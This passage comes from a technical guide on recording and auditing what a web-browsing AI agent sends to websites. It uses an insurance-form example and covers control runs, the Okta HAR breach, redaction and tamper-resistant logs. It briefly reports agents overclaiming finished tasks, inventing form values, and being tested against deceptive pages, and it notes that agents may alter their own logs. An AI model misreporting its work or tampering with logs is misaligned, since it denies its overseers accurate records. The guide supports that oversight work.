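| 6 | 15.8 | POST quotes.example/quote | `updatePrice` in form.js | All four values and `"mode": "preview"` |
| 7 | 16.1 | POST model.example/messages | None (proxy for the agent's program) | The third screenshot |
| 8 | 17.5 | POST quotes.example/draft | `saveDraft` in form.js | All four values |
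| 9 | 24.2 | GET quotes.example/privacy | Other | None, but has a prefetch label |
| 10 | 30.0 | POST metrics.example/b | m.js | 1,930 unreadable bytes |
| 11 | 31.4 | POST updates.example/check | None (proxy for the browser) | The browser's version |
| 12 | 36.1 | POST quotes.example/leave | form.js | `"submitted": false` |

The initiator column never contains the agent. Even for the page that the agent opened, the browser records only "Other". The evidence that the agent caused that request comes from its program's own log, which contains the command to open the page a tenth of a second earlier. Comparing the requests with the actions and screenshots gives these explanations:

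| No. | Most likely cause | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's command to open the page | The empty form, at 2.0 |
| 2 | The page loading a third party's script | Nothing |
| 3 | The site's script, after the agent left the postcode field | A list of addresses, at 7.0 |
| 4 and 8 | The site's autosave timer | Nothing |
| 5 | The third party's script, after the agent left the email field | Nothing |
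| 6 | The site's script, once every field had a value | An estimated price, at 16.0 and 24.5 |
| 7 | The agent's software | Nothing |
| 9 | The browser, because the pointer rested on the link | The pointer on the link, but not the privacy notice |
| 10 | A third party's script, perhaps on a timer | Nothing |
| 11 | The browser checking for updates | Nothing |
| 12 | The site's script, as the tab closed | No screenshot |

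The price request at 15.8 seconds is the most likely to cause a dispute. It contains the whole form, it goes to an address ending in "quote", and a price appears on the screen. A reviewer could reasonably think the agent had pressed the "Get my quote" button.

To find out what the button does, the tester asks a person to submit the form with different made-up data, much as ClawBench's annotators did. That person's click sends a POST request to the same address, but with `"mode": "final"`. A check of the method, address and status code alone would have failed the agent for submitting the form, which it had not done.

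If the logs are complete, they prove that the insurer's site received all four values by 15.8 seconds and that neither the browser nor the agent's program sent a final request like the one the person sent before the logs ended. If the 64-digit code matches a hash of the planted email address, tags.example received that address too.

The agent very likely never pressed the button. Its program recorded no click, and the site's exit report contains `"submitted": false`. But a bug in the program could have left a click out of its log, and only the site's developers know exactly what "submitted" means in their code. A timer probably triggered the two draft saves, since each was sent 2.0 seconds after the agent changed the last field.

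The logs don't show what metrics.example received, or whether the insurer deleted the preview or kept it so that a salesperson could call. They also can't rule out a later request, such as one from a service worker after the tab closed.

### Control runs

A control run repeats the session without the agent's input. The tester opens the form, leaves it untouched for 36 seconds and closes the tab. If the page load, the tracking script, the request to metrics.example, the update check and the exit report appear again, but the address lookup, the drafts, the hashed email, the price and the privacy notice do not, that would suggest the agent's typing and pointer movement triggered the missing traffic.

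The control run can also narrow down what the unreadable request contained. If metrics.example received 410 bytes in the control run instead of 1,930, the agent's activity probably added something to the payload. It could have been the text of the form, or just a list of clicks and key presses.

A second control run could test whether the price preview request needs a click. The tester fills in the form using only the keyboard and never presses Enter. If the browser still sends the request, no click is needed. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause easier to identify. Each version of the test needs several runs, because a live site may show different advertisements or test two designs on different visitors.

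Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Harness Matters* why the comparison is useful. They tested whether deceptive web pages led agents to do unsafe things, such as entering a card number that the task didn't require. They also ran versions of the pages without the deceptive text. One version of the Browser Use agent acted unsafely in 41.27 percent of the scored cases without the text and 36.30 percent with it. A tester who ran only the deceptive pages would have blamed the text for behaviour that was at least as common without it.

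Wu and colleagues also paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task. If an agent avoided the unsafe action but could not complete the harmless version either, they attributed the result to a lack of ability, not to caution. The quote form needs the same check, because an agent that can't find the submit button would also leave the form unsubmitted. The tester should run the task once with permission to submit.

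### Planted values and synchronised clocks

By planting a different value in each field, the tester can trace which fields a request included. Short values are less useful. A log with a million random digits would contain any particular five-digit number about ten times (1,000,000 / 100,000), so a search for 11873 could easily match part of a timestamp or an ID. An eleven-digit phone number would almost never match by chance. A form won't accept an eleven-digit mileage, so the tester has to look for the shorter number beside a field name or check whether it also appears in the control run.

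Agents sometimes replace the values they receive. On Insurify, Qwen 3.5 entered the user's Toronto postcode, which the American site rejected, and then used a New York ZIP code. In another run, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made up a phone number for a charity's form. Searching that request for the planted number would have found nothing, even though the form contained a phone number. The tester should therefore compare the planted values with what the agent typed before concluding that a value stayed in the browser. Finding a planted value in the agent's messages to its model doesn't show that a website received it.

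Matching requests to actions depends on how closely the clocks agree. If the agent program's clock ran half a second fast, it would record the email address at 15.5 seconds, after the tracker's request at 15.3. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that the tracker had obtained the address somewhere else. To measure the difference, the program can open a unique test URL at the start of the session and note the time. The same request appears in the browser's and proxy's logs, so the tester can compare the three times and correct the other timestamps. ClawBench's videos have 15 frames a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, so even a small difference between clocks could lead a reviewer to match a request to the wrong frame.

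Even with accurate clocks, a request that begins just after a click may have another cause. If a ten-minute session contained 145 background requests of the kind ClawBench counted, spread at random, the chance that at least one began within a second after any given click would be 21 percent (1 − e^(−145/600)). The initiator and the control run are better evidence of cause than a close match in time.

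### A 200 status and the site's own log

A status code of 200 shows that the server returned a normal response, but not that it stored anything or completed an order. Many sites return 200 with an error message in the body, such as "card declined". Chow and colleagues give an example of a program that Baya might write to update a user's biography on a forum. The program checks whether the request failed and whether the `success` field in the response is false.

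A redirect can be ambiguous too. Status 302 may lead to a confirmation page after a successful submission, or to a login page because the session has expired, so the tester has to check the destination. In the quote session, status 200 and a price in the response would show that the insurer's server had processed the preview, but not whether it had kept the user's details.

The site's own log can provide better evidence. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) presents six mock sites that record events such as choosing a train fare or adding an item to a basket. An agent passes a task only if the log contains all the required events with the right details. Basket events include the resulting quantity, so an agent that adds two items and then a third fails a task that requires two.

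Researchers compared the log with the agents' own claims for 24 combinations of model and agent software. In one combination, the agent declared every task finished, but the log confirmed only 59 percent of them. An agent's statement that it did not submit a form therefore also needs checking, although this result concerns claims about finished tasks, not claims about actions an agent didn't take.

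Wu and colleagues added similar logging to their test pages. A script records which button the agent clicked and what it entered, and sends this to the tester's server. This works even with commercial agents whose internal logs are secret. On a copy of the quote form, the script would show whether the agent pressed "Get my quote". The script also sends its own requests, which the tester has to exclude from the analysis.

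Testers can't add a script like this to someone else's server or read its database. To find out whether the insurer kept the preview, they could ask the company or wait to see if anyone calls the planted phone number. As with a planted email address, getting no call wouldn't prove that the insurer had discarded the information.

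## Which records are worth keeping, and what do they cost?

In the car insurance example, the tester kept screenshots, an HTTP archive (HAR) and two proxy logs. Few operators need all of these for every session, and network logs can expose passwords and private messages to anyone who obtains them.

### What each record includes

In this table, "yes" describes a tool's usual settings, and "depends on setup" means the operator has to change a setting or attach the tool in the right place. The entries for the proxy apply if the browser trusts the proxy's certificate and sends all its traffic through the proxy.

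| Record | Payload visible | Tab or script known | Worker traffic | Browser-internal traffic | Requests after the tab closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | No | No | No | No | No |
| Browser-side HAR | Yes | Yes | Depends on setup | No | Depends on setup |
| Intercepting proxy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetLog | Depends on setup | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connection log | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

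The connection log's "yes" cells are less reliable than the proxy's, because the log may not add an entry for a late request sent over a connection that is already open. Only the proxy and the connection log can also cover agent software that runs outside the browser.

### The Okta breach

A network log of a signed-in session can give someone else access to the account. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session token, often in a cookie, which the browser sends with later requests. Anyone who copies the token from a HAR file may be able to act as the user without a password until the token expires or the site cancels it.

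In 2023, an intruder stole session tokens from HAR files that customers had sent to Okta, which runs sign-in systems for other companies. Okta's support staff routinely asked for these files so they could reproduce faults (Okta, 2023). Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder had access to support files associated with 134 customers from 28 September to 17 October. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers.

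The intruder got in through a service account for the support system. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved to that Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the Google account or the employee's personal device.

Okta logged the downloads but did not notice them for 14 days. After a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 September, investigators searched the log entries for opened support cases, but the intruder had gone directly to a "Files" tab, which produced a different kind of entry. Investigators found the downloads only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious IP address. The log data also lacked the intruder's final hours of activity until Okta ran the query again.

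Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* later added that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta discovered this because one download was logged as larger than the report its staff had first recreated.

An agent that works in its user's account can produce the same kind of HAR file. Signing out after the capture makes the file's tokens useless if the site cancels them at sign-out, so the operator should check that it does before sharing the file.

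### Redaction

Chromium-based browsers have left cookies and authorization headers out of exported HAR files by default since version 130, according to *What is a HAR file?* by the software company Posit. GitLab's *Create HAR files* warns that a request's address or body can also contain session tokens, which this default doesn't remove. Posit usually needs the missing headers to diagnose a fault, so it tells customers how to include them.

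Okta now redacts HAR files on the customer's side before uploading them. According to Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces*, the redaction program replaces most cookies with the first characters of a hash and removes the values of fields whose names suggest sensitive data. It is not designed to remove information about the user, so Okta recommends recording with a test account. A password can also remain in the file if its field has an unusual name. Okta advises customers who typed a password during the recording to search the redacted file for it.

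Many session tokens contain readable details about the user and a signature that proves who issued the token. Okta's program removes the signature and leaves the details, so the token can't be used but an engineer can still read it. Cloudflare's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* describes the same approach. *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced a filter that companies can use to block uploads of HAR files that Cloudflare's tool hasn't sanitised. The tool marks each file it sanitises, and any later edit makes the filter treat the file as unsanitised.

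Redaction can also remove evidence, such as the cookies that link a request to an account. With Okta's hashes, a reviewer may still be able to see that two requests carried the same cookie. Okta's program also removes the contents of JavaScript files, which could have included the salt that a reviewer needs to test for a hashed email address. Redacting the text the agent typed removes evidence of what a draft contained.

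An operator who may need the evidence should keep the original under restricted access and share only a redacted copy.

### Size

Mughal and colleagues made 108 HAR files, which took up about 175 megabytes, or 1.6 megabytes each. Each file covered one page load and some scrolling. The researchers left out response bodies to save space and avoid collecting users' content. The pages averaged about 5.5 megabytes, so files with response bodies would have been more than four times as large. An agent session with 30 similar pages would produce about 49 megabytes of HAR files without response bodies and at least 215 megabytes with them.

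NetLog, Chrome's own network log, can have a size limit. When it reaches the limit, Chromium overwrites the oldest part of the log, so the record of a long session can lose its beginning. According to Chromium, NetLog can also stop after a set number of seconds, so it can miss the end of a session that runs longer than the operator expected.

### How recording changes the session

Installing a proxy's root certificate weakens the browser's own security checks. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring*, a 2021 paper, reports that researchers broadly agree that interception makes connections less secure. It cites an evaluation in which nearly all the interception products tested reduced security and many introduced severe vulnerabilities.

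According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Chrome doesn't apply Certificate Transparency to certificates from an authority that the computer's owner installed. Certificate Transparency uses public logs to help site owners notice certificates wrongly issued for their sites. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* says Chrome's limit on how long a certificate may remain valid doesn't apply to owner-installed authorities either. Chrome still shows its normal secure-connection sign, so a screenshot doesn't show that a proxy was reading the traffic.

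Anyone who stole the private key of the proxy's certificate authority could impersonate websites to any browser that trusted that authority. An operator should therefore install the root certificate only in a temporary browser environment and delete that environment afterwards.

A site may also detect the proxy. The first message of a TLS connection lists the encryption methods the sender supports. Sites can turn these details into a fingerprint that helps them recognise bots (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). A real browser's fingerprint normally matches the browser name in its headers (*When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, 2026). But a proxy opens its own connection to the site, so the site may receive the proxy's fingerprint with Chrome's name and treat the agent as a bot.

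*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that most popular sites use delivery networks that can detect bots. The proxy could therefore cause an agent to face a CAPTCHA or refusal that it otherwise wouldn't. Blocking service workers can also change a session.

An operator can check whether recording changed the result by repeating the task without the proxy, but one comparison isn't enough because traffic can vary between runs with the same settings. In the study by Mughal and colleagues, one page made between 421 and 1,123 requests across three such runs.

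### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands or edit files may be able to change or delete its own log, even by accident, for example when it deletes a folder of temporary files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple JSON log, which malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. A HAR file saved in the agent's container has the same weakness.

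One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous entry. If someone later edits an entry, the hashes no longer match. But a hash chain can't reveal a request that the software never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes another preprint's test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

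An operator can run the proxy on a separate machine and copy its entries to storage that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the United States standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. This setup doesn't stop the operator from altering the log. If a customer might later dispute the log, the operator can give a third party a hash of the file immediately after the session. The hash would reveal later changes, but not anything the operator removed beforehand.

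Logs outside the agent's reach can still have gaps. The monitoring company Datadog found that changing some agent settings in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not produce the log entries that Microsoft's documentation described.

### Retention and other people's data

Copilot Studio keeps its detailed computer-use logs for seven days by default, according to Microsoft. An administrator can extend this to 33,554,432 minutes, or about 64 years. Entering 0 keeps the logs forever instead of preventing storage.

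Another setting leaves screenshots out of these logs, but neither setting affects the agent's transcripts, which still include them. According to Microsoft, people who build agents can by default view and download the transcripts of agents they have access to. Administrators can also send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, which keeps them for 180 days by default, according to Microsoft's documentation for a related product, Security Copilot. Deleting an agent's logs may therefore mean deleting them in three places.

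Keeping records for seven days is often enough to debug a failed run but may not be enough to investigate a disclosure. Senol and colleagues received marketing emails over the six weeks after they typed addresses into forms. Okta identified the compromised account 18 days after the intruder first gained access. If Okta had kept its logs for only seven days, it would have deleted the entries from the first 11 days by then.

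Keeping logs longer also exposes other people's data for longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete log a high-value target because it can contain the full task and any personal data the agent retrieved. If an agent looks up one phone number in a company directory, the server may send the details of a hundred employees even though the page displays only ten, and a log with response bodies would contain all hundred. NetLog combines events from every running Chrome profile, so it can include the browsing of someone else who uses the same computer.

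Operators can reduce this exposure by giving the agent a separate browser and not logging response bodies they don't need. They can also encrypt sensitive fields and limit who may read the log and for what purpose.

### Which records suit which purpose?

No known study has tested how long a log should continue after an agent's last action. The times suggested here are estimates based on autosave timers, exit reports and delayed messages.

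**Debugging a failed run** usually calls for a screen recording and a browser-side HAR file that includes response bodies, since these may contain the error message. The operator should keep capturing until all requests have finished, then for about ten seconds after the tab closes. If the problem involves a saved draft, the operator should leave the page open for at least 70 seconds, because some sites save only once a minute.

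Showing a user what the agent did requires a recording and a short summary of the network log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agent developers build interfaces where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. For the insurance form, the summary could state that the insurer received the user's email address and phone number in a draft, but that the log contains no final submission. A raw HAR file would be harder to understand and could expose the user's session tokens.

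If the agent submits something, capture should continue until the site confirms the submission, then for about ten seconds after the tab closes. If the agent leaves a form open for the user to check, capture should continue until the form closes. The operator shouldn't keep the page open just to extend the log, because that gives the site more time to save a draft it might not otherwise have received.

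To investigate a suspected disclosure, the operator needs separate proxies for the browser and the agent's software, and a HAR file from the browser to help identify what caused each request. A connection log can reveal traffic that bypassed the proxies. The operator should keep the unredacted originals for at least six weeks, out of the agent's reach, because marketing emails can take that long to arrive.

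Capture should continue for at least 30 minutes after the tabs close, with the browser still running. In the chair example, the order left the browser 17 minutes after the agent clicked "Send". If the connection had taken longer to return, 30 minutes might not have been enough. An investigator can save a copy of the browser profile and look for unsent messages in the copy while offline. The investigator can then delete the original before ending the capture, so that no message can leave afterwards.

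People often become suspicious of an ordinary session only after it has ended and the operator has deleted most of the records. An investigator can then repeat the task with planted values and full logging. The repeat can show what the site does with typed text now, but the site may have changed since the original session.
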